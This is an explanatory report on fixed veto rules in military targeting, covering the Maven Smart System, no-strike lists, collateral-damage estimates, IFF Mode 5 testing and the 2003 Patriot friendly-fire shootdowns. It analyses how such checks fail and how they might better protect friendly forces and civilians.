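# Friend-or-foe identification, no-strike lists and collateral-damage limits as hard vetoes on algorithmic targeting

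## What a hard veto is and which checks can serve as one

In military targeting, a hard veto is a fixed rule that blocks an attack whenever a stated condition holds, whatever the software or officer proposing the attack has concluded. Armed forces have long used such rules. An air-defence crew holds fire on an aircraft that sends back the right coded reply, and planners do not attack a hospital that appears on a list of protected sites. These rules matter more now that software proposes targets faster than staff can examine them, because a rule that can only block attacks seems like an easy way to catch the worst mistakes. Whether it catches them depends largely on factors outside the software, such as how old a database entry is or whether a radio has stopped working.

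### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 and used computer vision to sort through drone video that nobody had time to watch. By 2024, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Maven puts all of these feeds, including satellite and drone imagery, radar and intercepted communications, on one map.

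The system's computer-vision models pick out a possible target in imagery and draw a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. When a user selects the target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Since late 2024 the system has also included a large language model, at first Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

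Officers supposedly review every target before a strike order goes out, but a person may have little left to do after that approval. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* describes an example that Palantir gave to Rozouvan, in which the software sent the target to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot had only to release the missile.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS puts that at ten times what was possible before the system existed. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026), and the total reached 13,000 in 38 days. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that a cell of about 20 people using Maven in exercises could match the performance of an Iraq war targeting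 cell with more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that load, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The error rate of the recommendations is not public. CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" but gives no error rate, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on how the system had performed in Iran. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's arrival reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The argument for a veto does not depend on a high error rate, since even a one percent rate across 13,000 targets would mean 130 wrong ones. The software is also spreading. A Pentagon official told Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart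 System*, that the number of users had doubled from about 50,000 since January. Poland signed a contract for it in November, according to Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

### Refusing and warning

A hard veto can remove targets from a list, but it can never add one or move one up the ranking. If software and staff together propose a set of targets, R, and the veto applies to a set of objects, V, the forces may attack only what is in R and not in V. Designers can therefore combine several vetoes without putting anything new under attack. A broken veto can only let through an object that would have been attacked without it, or spare one that the forces could lawfully have hit. However, staff who trust the veto may propose targets more carelessly, which would enlarge R.

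A warning that a check has failed can look much like a hard veto on a screen, but the user can dismiss it and proceed. The difference mattered in the strike that hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab on the first day of the war. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report based on unnamed sources, says that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence and approved the strikes for "expediency". Both of the Pentagon's targeting databases indicated that records needed updating before use, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises an earlier CNN report. A senior officer had to approve a target before it could join the strike list, but could do so with the warning still in place. A hard veto on the same condition would have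 kept the target off the list until an analyst rechecked the record.

Platforms of this type can flag how recent their data is and prompt further verification, but only if planners configure them to do so, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* points out.

A faster tempo widens the difference between a warning and a veto. A veto needs no one's attention unless someone wants to contest it. A warning works only if someone reads it and thinks about it, and attention is scarce at one target every 86 seconds. Klare cites Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the habit of relying on what the machine presents.

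People can rewrite the rule behind any veto, and they can take a site off a protected list. A veto is hard if any such change has to go through whoever keeps the rule or the record, and that person is not the officer who wants the strike. If that officer can delete the entry and proceed, the check is only a warning.

### Three checks that can refuse

The oldest of the checks is a friend reply. In identification friend or foe (IFF), a device called an interrogator sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly platform answers with a valid code. Mode 5, the current standard among NATO forces, encrypts the exchange. The purpose is to prevent fratricide, the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces. A valid reply shows that the challenged platform carries a working transponder with current codes. The check cannot show that anything is hostile. It also does not protect airliners,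 which do not carry the military codes, or friendly people and platforms that cannot or do not answer.

The no-strike list is a database of sites, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack while those sites keep their protected status. A no-strike check compares a proposed target with the list. Palantir sells a version called "collateral concern check", which searches the area within a set distance of the target, as an engineer at the company explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The search always covers the global No Strike List; commanders choose what other data to add and can run several such checks during the targeting process. The search is a hard veto only if a match stops the process, and is a warning if a match just shows the user a note. A match shows that somebody once recorded a protected site at that place,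 but not what the building is used for today. The check also misses a clinic that nobody entered in the list or a column of refugees on a road.

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) predicts the harm a planned strike would do to civilians and civilian objects, using such information as the weapon, the surrounding buildings and the number of people likely to be inside them. Commanders compare the result with a collateral-damage limit called the casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which they must either seek higher approval or call off the strike. The limit is a hard veto only if they must call off the strike. If the decision goes to a more senior officer instead, the attack may still go ahead. Unlike the no-strike list, the estimate can take account of civilians in unlisted buildings. But it cannot establish who is actually in the building at the time of the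 strike. It is also calculated on the assumption that the target has been identified correctly, so it will leave out a family that the software has mistaken for a militia cell.

### The two errors, and what happens on no answer

Each check can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to block an attack on a friendly or protected object, which is a missed veto (a false negative), or it can block an attack on a lawful target, which is a wrongful veto (a false positive). The examples below are illustrations, not real incidents.

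| Check | Missed veto | Wrongful veto | What "no answer" looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend reply | A friendly jet has a dead transponder | An enemy aircraft carries a captured transponder with valid codes | No valid reply comes back |
| Protected-site entry | A school opened after the last update | A former hospital, now an arms depot, still has its entry | The search finds no entry, or fails to run |
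| Collateral-damage limit | The estimate assumes an empty building that is full | The estimate counts residents who have fled | Nobody has made an estimate |

The arms depot has a stale record, a database entry that was once right but no longer matches the site. A stale record can block a strike on a military target, as the old hospital entry does for the depot, or allow one on a protected site, such as a school still listed as military.

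Missed vetoes kill people whom the check existed to protect. Wrongful vetoes also have victims, who are harder to count, so tuning every check towards refusal is dangerous too. *Critical Considerations in Developing Improved Capability To Identify Aircraft*, a 1982 report from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, described how American fighter crews often could not make full use of missiles that could hit aircraft beyond visual range, because they could not be sure what they were shooting at. They had to fly close enough to see the other aircraft, which left them more exposed to enemy fire. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that fear of fratricide was the primary constraint on using air-defence fighters and air-defence missiles in the same area.

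Designers therefore face an important choice about whether the system should hold fire or let the attack proceed by default when a check returns no answer. With a no-strike list, the system almost has to let the attack proceed when the search finds no entry, because most lawful targets are not on the list and holding fire would forbid almost every attack. If the search fails to run, the software can sensibly hold fire until it works again. With a collateral-damage limit, staff planning a strike for the next day can wait for an estimate, but troops under fire may not be able to.

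The choice is hardest for IFF, because a reply is much stronger evidence than silence. A valid reply strongly suggests a friend, since an enemy would need both the equipment and the current codes to fake one. Silence may mean an enemy, a civilian or a broken transponder. In an invented example, 180 of 200 aircraft are friendly, 10 are hostile and 10 are airliners. Friendly transponders answer 95 percent of the time, and nothing else sends a valid reply. The 171 aircraft that answer are all friends, and 29 are silent: 9 friends, 10 enemies and 10 airliners. If a crew fired on every silent aircraft, about two-thirds of its targets would be friends or airliners. With one hostile aircraft instead of ten, 19 of the 20 silent aircraft would be friends or airliners, even though the transponders work equally well. The meaning of silence therefore depends heavily on who else is flying, which the IFF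 equipment cannot measure.

### What a veto needs in order to work

For a veto to save a protected object, four things must hold:

- someone has recorded the object as protected;
- the record is current;
- the check runs and finds the match;
- the people in charge honour the refusal.

Similar conditions apply to a friendly aircraft. It needs a transponder and the valid codes for that day, the interrogator has to challenge it and pick up the reply, and the crew has to hold fire. A failure at any point removes the protection, however well the other parts work. Faster software helps mainly with running the check. Intelligence staff have to keep records current, which is slow work often done long before anyone plans a strike, and honouring a refusal depends on command.

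A learned model might weigh more evidence than a fixed rule, but the main reason to use fixed rules is that people can inspect, test and predict them. If a rule refuses any aim point within 200 metres of a listed hospital, a lawyer can read it and object that 200 metres is too short, and a tester can enter every hospital on the list and count the refusals. The same coordinates and the same list give the same answer every time. A learned model gets its behaviour from training examples, and its weaknesses may show up only in use. Soldiers working with Maven told Probasco's team that they noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted. They worked with the developers to improve it quickly, but they could do so only after someone had noticed the problem, and a retrained model needs testing again.

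A predictable check can still be wrong, because a fixed rule that reads a wrong record will give the same wrong answer every time. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) recounts that a Defense Intelligence Agency database listed the Minab school as a military facility, in an entry that nobody had updated since at least 2013, and that Maven processed that list. A veto that relied on the same entry would not have refused the target. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both the recommendation and the check meant to catch its errors. A check with its own source of information protects against this. An IFF check has one, because the reply comes from the aircraft itself. A no-strike list has one if separate staff compile it from separate sources. A collateral-damage estimate is more doubtful, since it may well start from the same imagery and target file as the recommendation.

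## IFF Mode 5: how the reply is obtained and what tests found

An IFF reply doesn't depend on a stored record that may be out of date, but the exchange can fail in other ways. Both ends need the same secret keys and synchronized clocks, the radio signal has to arrive, and software has to match the reply to the right aircraft. Mode 5 handles the radio and the cryptography far better than Mode 4, the system it replaced. When American testers evaluated Mode 5 between 2011 and 2013, the most serious faults they found were in the ships and missile batteries that had to use the replies.

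### One challenge, step by step

When a radar detects an object, its software opens a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The track does not show whose aircraft it is. To find out, an interrogator sends a coded challenge through a directional antenna at 1030 MHz, and any transponder that accepts the challenge replies at 1090 MHz. Civil air traffic control uses the same two frequencies, according to *Overview of Secondary Surveillance Radar (SSR) and Identification Friend/Foe (IFF) Systems*, a briefing Messina wrote as chief engineer of Telephonics, which makes interrogators.

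A cryptographic computer at the interrogator encrypts each challenge with a secret key and the time of day. A cryptographic computer on the aircraft, loaded with the same key, checks the challenge, and the transponder replies only if both the key and the time match. An enemy who imitates the signal without the key gets no answer, and a recording of an old challenge stops working once the time has moved on. This protects the aircraft, because every reply gives away its position.

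The transponder encrypts its reply and sends it after a short random delay. The interrogator decodes the reply, checks that it is valid and works out where it came from. Each nautical mile of distance adds about 12.36 microseconds to the round trip. If 618 microseconds remain after the software subtracts the transponder's delays, the aircraft is 50 nautical miles away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing.

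Software then compares that position with the radar tracks and labels the matching track as a friend. Matching is harder when many aircraft are present. The interrogator may pick up a reply to another interrogator's challenge, or receive the same reply twice, once directly and once reflected off a hillside. Messina ranks such reflections among the largest causes of poor performance. If the software labels the wrong track, an enemy flying close to a friend may gain protection and the friend may lose it.

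### Where the answer can stop a weapon

A friend label prevents a launch only if the weapon system or its crew acts on it. Fire-control software can apply a hard veto by refusing to launch at any track with a friend label. Patriot, the US Army's long-range air-defence missile system, sorts tracks into friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile, according to *FM 44-15*, an Army field manual. The term "assumed friend" suggests that a track can get that label on weaker evidence than a valid coded reply, so designers would have to decide which labels block a launch.

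The gunner of a shoulder-fired Stinger missile hears the result as beeps. *FM 44-46*, another Army manual, lists two beeps for a positive friend (a valid Mode 4 reply), one for a possible friend (a reply in Mode 3, which airliners also use) and many for an unknown aircraft. Silence means that the equipment has malfunctioned. The gunner decides what to do next, so in this form IFF is a warning and not a hard veto. The signals do let the gunner distinguish an aircraft that did not answer from a check that did not run, which is impossible if a system shows both as "unknown".

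Commanders can also block fire by order, without any IFF reply. In the 1991 Gulf War they kept Patriot batteries under a permanent order not to fire at aircraft, according to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of *Who Goes There*. No ground-based air defence shot down a friendly aircraft in that war, although friendly pilots often strayed into the Army's defended areas. Patriot also contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft, which was acceptable when the coalition controlled the sky but would not be against a strong air force.

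### What Mode 5 changed

The US military fielded Mode 4 in the 1960s. According to the trade magazine European Security & Defence, a Mode 4 reply showed only that the aircraft had the right code, which changed once a day. In 1995 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered a replacement, Mode 5, and other NATO countries joined the work. Mode 5 codes change every few seconds, so an enemy who worked out one could use it only briefly.

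Mode 5's new waveform spreads the signal over a wider band of frequencies, which helps the receiver pick it out of interference. Messina says Mode 5 has about twice the range of Mode 4 and measures distance four times as accurately. These are a manufacturer's figures, but the Pentagon's test office also found a significant improvement.

Mode 4 transponders all waited the same time before answering, so replies from two jets flying 150 metres apart in formation reached the interrogator within a microsecond of each other and overlapped. Pilots worked around this by having only the leader answer, which left the others relying on the radar operator to work out which aircraft belonged to the formation. With Mode 5's random reply delay, the replies usually arrive at different times and the interrogator can read each one.

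Mode 5 has two levels in use. Level 1 is question and answer, as in Mode 4, but the reply can carry the individual platform's identification number and a code for its country. Level 2 adds the platform's latitude, longitude and altitude from its own navigation system. A Level 2 transponder sends this position report when challenged and also broadcasts it at intervals without a challenge. Messina estimates that ordinary antennas can pick up these broadcasts at about 50 nautical miles. The report makes it much easier to attach a reply to the right track, since the software can search a volume of sky roughly ten thousand times smaller, but a platform with no navigation data cannot send one. A Level 1 transponder that receives a Level 2 challenge gives a Level 1 reply.

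The change that matters most for a veto is the lethal interrogation, a special challenge that only armed platforms may send, as a last attempt to get a valid reply before firing. It draws a reply even from a transponder in standby, according to *Mark XIIA IFF*, a 2012 report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Collins Aerospace, which makes IFF equipment, says the same of platforms under radio silence. A pilot can stop answering routine challenges to avoid detection and still have some protection from friendly missiles.

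The lethal interrogation gets no reply from a transponder that has lost power. Messina's list of message formats shows that it needs valid keys and time like any other challenge, so it also fails for an aircraft with the wrong key. It is sent after somebody has decided to shoot. It is a hard veto only if the firing sequence waits for the answer and stops when a valid one arrives.

### The trials of 2011 to 2013

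The US Navy, Army and Air Force each developed some of their own Mode 5 equipment, with several manufacturers, instead of running a single programme. DOT&E began overseeing the work in 2006 because it feared that the equipment would not work together. *Identifying friendly forces to become easier for AWACS* (Welsh, 2010) describes test flights in which an airborne warning aircraft interrogated F-15 fighters, with jamming in some of the tests. The programme manager called the preliminary results positive, but her team had not yet finished analysing the data.

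The Navy held its main operational test in October and November 2011. It covered shipboard interrogators and transponders on ships and aircraft, and the Air Force tested its own equipment on F-15s alongside. Bad weather and mistakes in running the test limited the data. DOT&E still found that the individual components met their performance requirements and did much better than Mode 4. It did not have enough data to judge how the whole system would work under realistic conditions, but the Navy approved full-rate production in July 2012.

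No hardware or software failed during that test, but batteries ran down quickly, anti-tamper features tripped too easily, and operators had trouble loading the cryptographic keys. An aircraft whose crew cannot load the key cannot answer a Mode 5 interrogation, just as if it had no transponder.

The integration faults were worse. Mode 5 did not fit properly into Aegis, the combat system that controls air-defence missiles on US Navy cruisers and destroyers. DOT&E warned that the problems "could cause incorrect engagement decisions with potentially severe consequences". Identification data also failed to move accurately and promptly through the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that lets ships and aircraft share radar tracks. A valid reply could therefore reach one antenna without the right crew seeing it in time. Shipboard display faults came up again in December 2024, when the cruiser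 USS Gettysburg fired on American jets.

A larger trial followed in June 2013 off the US East Coast. For two weeks, American and allied aircraft with equipment from different manufacturers flew as friendly and opposing forces, under the control of an Aegis destroyer, an airborne warning aircraft or controllers on the ground. They completed 272 of 294 planned sorties, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* for fiscal 2013. The sortie count does not show how many friends the interrogators recognised, and DOT&E's three annual reports give no public identification rate.

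The final assessment appeared in July 2014, and DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* summarises it. The transponders and interrogators worked together on a range of platforms, including F-15 and F-16 fighters, Army Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters, the Navy's E-2C radar aircraft and the Army's Sentinel radar. DOT&E found no new faults in Mode 5 itself. It did find three problems around it:

- Patriot and Aegis could not make full use of the lethal interrogation. The details are classified.
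- Aegis could not come online at the start of its part in the exercise, because the published instructions for starting up its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong.
- Some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications directly over Link 16, the main NATO tactical data link, because they used different versions of the message standard.

After the exercise, analysts had to reconstruct the missing Mode 5 data by a slow and complicated method that a crew in combat could not use. If a radar aircraft identifies a friend but cannot send the result to a missile battery, the battery's crew still sees an unknown track.

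The Navy corrected the Aegis manual. DOT&E called for another joint test of Patriot and Aegis, and the services planned software fixes over several years, so the results do not show how either system performs today. They are still the best public evidence on where Mode 5 fails, and they point mostly to the link between the IFF equipment and the weapon. Patriot and Aegis, which do much of the shooting, had the most trouble with the feature meant to stop them from hitting friendly forces.

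### Fielding in 2025 and 2026

NATO withdrew approval for Mode 4 on 30 June 2020. Mode 4 sets cannot read Mode 5 exchanges, so members had to fit new equipment. *New system reduces the risk of friendly fire*, by the procurement agency DE&S, reports that Britain put £260 million into installing it on more than 400 aircraft, ships, vehicles and radars of 31 types. NAVAIR's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* reports that the US Navy's programme office has counted its 10,000th Mode 5-capable transponder. NATO upgraded its own fleet of radar aircraft but left the rest to member states. After the deadline, it told European Security & Defence that it would be "premature to say" when they would all finish. India and South Africa were still using Mode 4 at that time.

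By 2025 Mode 5 was routine enough for buyers to be replacing older sets:

- In June 2025 the US Navy was paying BAE Systems to refresh its common transponder, which will meet the newer Mark XIIB standard, according to Naval Today's *BAE Systems to upgrade IFF transponder under 30M US Navy deal* (2025).
- In January 2026 NATO's procurement agency signed a three-year contract with the Turkish company ASELSAN for interrogators for shoulder-fired missiles, as described in Army Recognition's *NATO awards ASELSAN contract to add friend or foe identification* (2026).
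- In April 2026 the US Army awarded the manufacturer Sagetech a ten-year contract worth up to $248.5 million for a new aircraft transponder. It broadcasts encrypted position and velocity to other friendly aircraft, a feature called Level 2-B, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Phase 3 $248.5M IDIQ* (2026).

The F-16's newest equipment is at an earlier stage. BAE Systems announced in October 2026 that its new combined interrogator and transponder for the fighter had passed certification. D'Urso (2026) explains in *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration* that the certificate covers only the box, and the US Air Force still has to test it in the aircraft. The box is meant to fit in the space of the older sets, which saves installation work, but the trials of 2011 to 2013 are a good reason to wait for the aircraft tests before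 relying on it.

The Italian Ministry of Defence's *New Generation Identification Friend or Foe (NGIFF) National Autonomous Certification Capability (NACC)* (2025) follows NATO policy and requires laboratory tests of the IFF unit, ground tests after installation, and flight tests. For ships and ground radars, tests against cooperating aircraft replace the flight tests. An independent organisation must run or witness the tests.

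Each certificate applies to one configuration. The holder must report later changes, and the authority decides whether they need new tests or only a review of documents. This works if engineers notice that a change affects IFF, which they might not do when updating the software for a ship's display.

### What must be ready before the challenge

Even certified equipment works only after someone has obtained the current keys and loaded them into both cryptographic computers. The United States tightly controls access to the keys. In 2011 a joint military office issued the Mode 4 keys, the National Security Agency issued the Mode 5 test key, and foreign buyers had to go through a release process, according to *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2011), a memo from DSCA, the Pentagon's arms-sales agency. An ally with a Mode 5 transponder may therefore be unable to answer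 an American challenge if its keys have not arrived or have expired.

The interrogator's and transponder's clocks must also agree, because Mode 5 codes last only seconds. A transponder whose clock has drifted too far will reject a genuine challenge. On Italy's certification application form, applicants state where a platform gets its time and whether it updates automatically or by hand. Fast-changing codes make things harder for an enemy, but they also mean that clock drift can stop a friend from replying, which was hardly a problem when codes lasted a day.

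The transponder must also have power and a clear antenna. The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had a transponder that was not working. Aircraft need one antenna on top and one underneath so that a challenge can reach them from above or below. The interrogator must then match the reply to the correct track. Crews can check some of these conditions before takeoff, but not all will last through the flight.

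### Why asking again helps only up to a point

A crew that gets no answer can send another challenge. Suppose, hypothetically, that each challenge fails to get a reply from 10 percent of friends and that these failures are independent. Two challenges would then miss 1 percent of friends, and three would miss 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that 2 percent of the transponders are dead. Among 1,000 friendly aircraft, 20 will never answer, and each challenge misses 10 percent of the other 980. Rounded to whole aircraft, the results are:

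| Challenges sent | Working transponders still unheard | Dead transponders | Silent friends |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 98 | 20 | 118 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

After three challenges, 2.1 percent of friends have still not replied, and further challenges cannot bring that below 2 percent. Most friends who are silent after the first challenge have working transponders and may well answer the next, but about 95 percent of those still silent after the third have dead ones. Even a third silence therefore does not prove that the target is an enemy.

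Real misses are not independent either. In Messina's sample calculation for a range of 200 nautical miles, the challenge arrives with only a little more than twice the power that the transponder needs. A wing that comes between the antennas during a turn could use up that margin. Messina gives 2.2 to 6.6 milliseconds as the usual gap between challenges, so a jet flying at 250 metres a second moves less than four metres between the first challenge and the third. If the wing blocks the first, it will probably block all three. A challenge on the antenna's next rotation, typically one to twelve seconds later, has a better chance of getting through, but the crew may not have that long if the object could be a missile.

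To find the other 20 aircraft, a crew needs evidence that does not come from the transponder. Radar can sometimes track an aircraft from takeoff, so the crew can identify it by its airfield. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* notes that the radar may lose the track behind mountains or confuse two aircraft flying close together. This evidence is weaker than a coded reply but fails for different reasons.

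### Who is outside the system

Airliners have transponders but answer only in civil modes. In the United States, every aircraft at 10,000 feet or above in controlled airspace must carry a transponder that reports its altitude, and nearly all commercial traffic uses Mode S, which gives each aircraft its own address. A civil reply is useful evidence that an aircraft is an airliner, but an enemy can send one too because these modes use no secret keys. A Mode 5 check therefore needs a separate rule to protect civilians, such as a ban on firing at anything that follows an air route and gives a civil reply.

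Radar can also help, because the spinning blades inside a jet engine change the echo in a way that is characteristic of the engine. This should at least separate a fighter from a large transport, but it may not separate a military transport from an airliner. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* gives the example of the Boeing 757 and the military C-17, which can use the same engine.

Most ground troops carry no transponder. Some forces are adding a "reverse" mode, in which an aircraft challenges vehicles or units on the ground before attacking. NATO has a technical standard for this mode, but in February 2025 the Italian Ministry of Defence noted that the alliance had no standard procedure for checking that it did not interfere with ordinary Mode 5. Italy wrote its own laboratory test but did not require testing on the finished platform. Even a perfect reverse mode would protect only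 the units that carried it, and infantry on foot would have to add the set and its batteries to an already heavy load.

Weight and power are the main reasons small drones lack Mode 5. DSIAC's *Small/Micro Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Transponder Survey*, by a Pentagon information centre, found eleven small Mode 5-capable sets that weighed between 1 and 7 pounds with encryption, against 12 pounds for the common transponder in fighter aircraft. The equipment has since shrunk, and Sagetech's *MX12B Datasheet Certified Mode 5 IFF Micro Transponder* (2025) lists a mass of 190 grams and a standby power draw of 7 watts, including 3 watts for the cryptographic computer. A large surveillance drone can carry that easily, but the transponder alone would add almost a fifth to the weight of a one-kilogram quadcopter. A unit that expects to lose several quadcopters a day also has little reason to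 put a certified transponder and secret keys on each one.

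## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An aircraft with a certified transponder can also fail to answer an IFF challenge. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American fighter pilot fired on a Patriot radar. The best documented case is the loss of the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710, whose crew believed that their IFF was working. The aircraft did not answer the battery's challenge, and the Patriot software treated the missing reply as one sign of an enemy missile.

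### One minute to decide

ZG710 was the second of a pair of Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

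The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from ballistic missiles. Its crew were watching for those when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They challenged the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The Cove, an Australian Army website, puts the time from the classification to the hit at three minutes and adds that the crew challenged the track again before firing.

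The RAF Board of Inquiry found that ZG710's descent had matched the anti-radiation missile profile programmed into the Patriot computer. The Army had based that profile on many such missiles from around the world, and the board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not concentrate on spotting false alarms.

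US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were "not sufficiently robust" to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. The British account is more useful to anyone designing a veto, because transponders will sometimes fail and this crew killed two allies while following the rules.

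### The IFF chain, link by link

Ground crew tested ZG710's Mode 4 equipment before engine start, and it passed. An RAF unit with Rapier air-defence missiles, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, logged no fault. The navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. The Rapier unit's log is weak evidence that it had, since the lack of a fault report does not prove that the unit challenged ZG710 that night and received a reply.

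The most likely explanation was a power supply failure. Some power failures in the Tornado's IFF did not set off a cockpit warning, so the crew could see that the switches were set correctly but could not tell that the equipment had stopped working. The RAF had procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow them only if they knew about the failure. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

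The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working. The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The board believed that these limited communications might have made it harder to get the codes, and counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

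Mode 1 could have saved the aircraft only if the fault was confined to the Mode 4 equipment. If the whole transponder had lost power, it could not have replied in any mode.

The missing data link may have mattered more than the missing codes. The board thought a crew with a wider picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as friendly, even without working IFF. The Cove notes that the other Tornado in the pair had working IFF and that ZG710 was following the published airspace procedures. A crew with that information would have had good reason to doubt the missile symbol.

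McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, analysed the accident by looking for missing controls across the whole system of people and equipment, instead of tracing a chain of broken parts. McCarthy found that the battery relied on a single means of identification, Mode 4, and should have had a backup. For ZG710, a track from another radar would have been a better backup than a second code from the same transponder.

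### Silence as evidence of a missile

A Patriot crew's standing orders determine what it may do about a track that does not answer. UPI (2003) described three settings:

- Under "weapons free", the crew may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.
- Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

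Under weapons free, a crew may by default attack an aircraft that does not answer an IFF check, but under weapons tight it must hold fire until other evidence shows that the aircraft is hostile. The Cove reports that the battery was under weapons tight, so the lack of an answer should not have been enough reason to fire.

The way Patriot classified missiles weakened that protection. According to the Ministry of Defence, the system identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, "including the lack of an IFF response". A missing reply therefore contributed to the positive identification that weapons tight required. When the crew then challenged the track and got no reply, this could look like separate confirmation that it was a missile, even though that classification was already based partly on the missing reply.

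The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The veto existed, but it depended on a working transponder. The transponder fault was a common-cause failure because it removed both the crew's veto and the one fact that would have ruled out a missile in the software's classification.

A stricter setting might not have saved ZG710, since even weapons hold allows crews to fire in self-defence. An order not to fire at aircraft, like the one in force in 1991, might not have stopped a crew who believed they were looking at a missile. Both rules depend on the target being classified correctly.

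A missing transponder reply is still some evidence of a missile, but its strength depends on what else is flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war. If 1 percent of them had a dead transponder, and 1 percent of those matched the missile profile at some point, Patriot crews would have seen about four friendly aircraft that gave no reply and looked like missiles. If Iraq had also fired four anti-radiation missiles, half of the tracks that met the criteria would have been friendly aircraft. Iraq fired none, so every such track would have been a friendly aircraft.

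A narrower flight profile would have excluded more aircraft, as would requiring some evidence that did not come from IFF. If a track had to meet every criterion, removing the lack of an IFF reply from the list would not have solved the problem, because a silent aircraft with the right descent would still have met the remaining criteria.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18C

On 25 March an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a radar after receiving a warning that it had targeted the aircraft. The missile damaged the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but hurt nobody, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* listed this among the times a Patriot had failed to distinguish friend from enemy. The official finding, in the Defense Science Board's public summary, is only that a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that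 the pilot believed to be an enemy missile system.

The public evidence does not establish that the Patriot software had classified the F-16 as hostile, because a radar can lock on to an aircraft without that classification. Lock-ons were common enough to worry pilots. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, quotes one who complained that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis" and was relieved that the Patriots now had one fewer radar. Ordinary IFF did not protect the battery, because the interrogator was on the ground and the transponder was in the aircraft.

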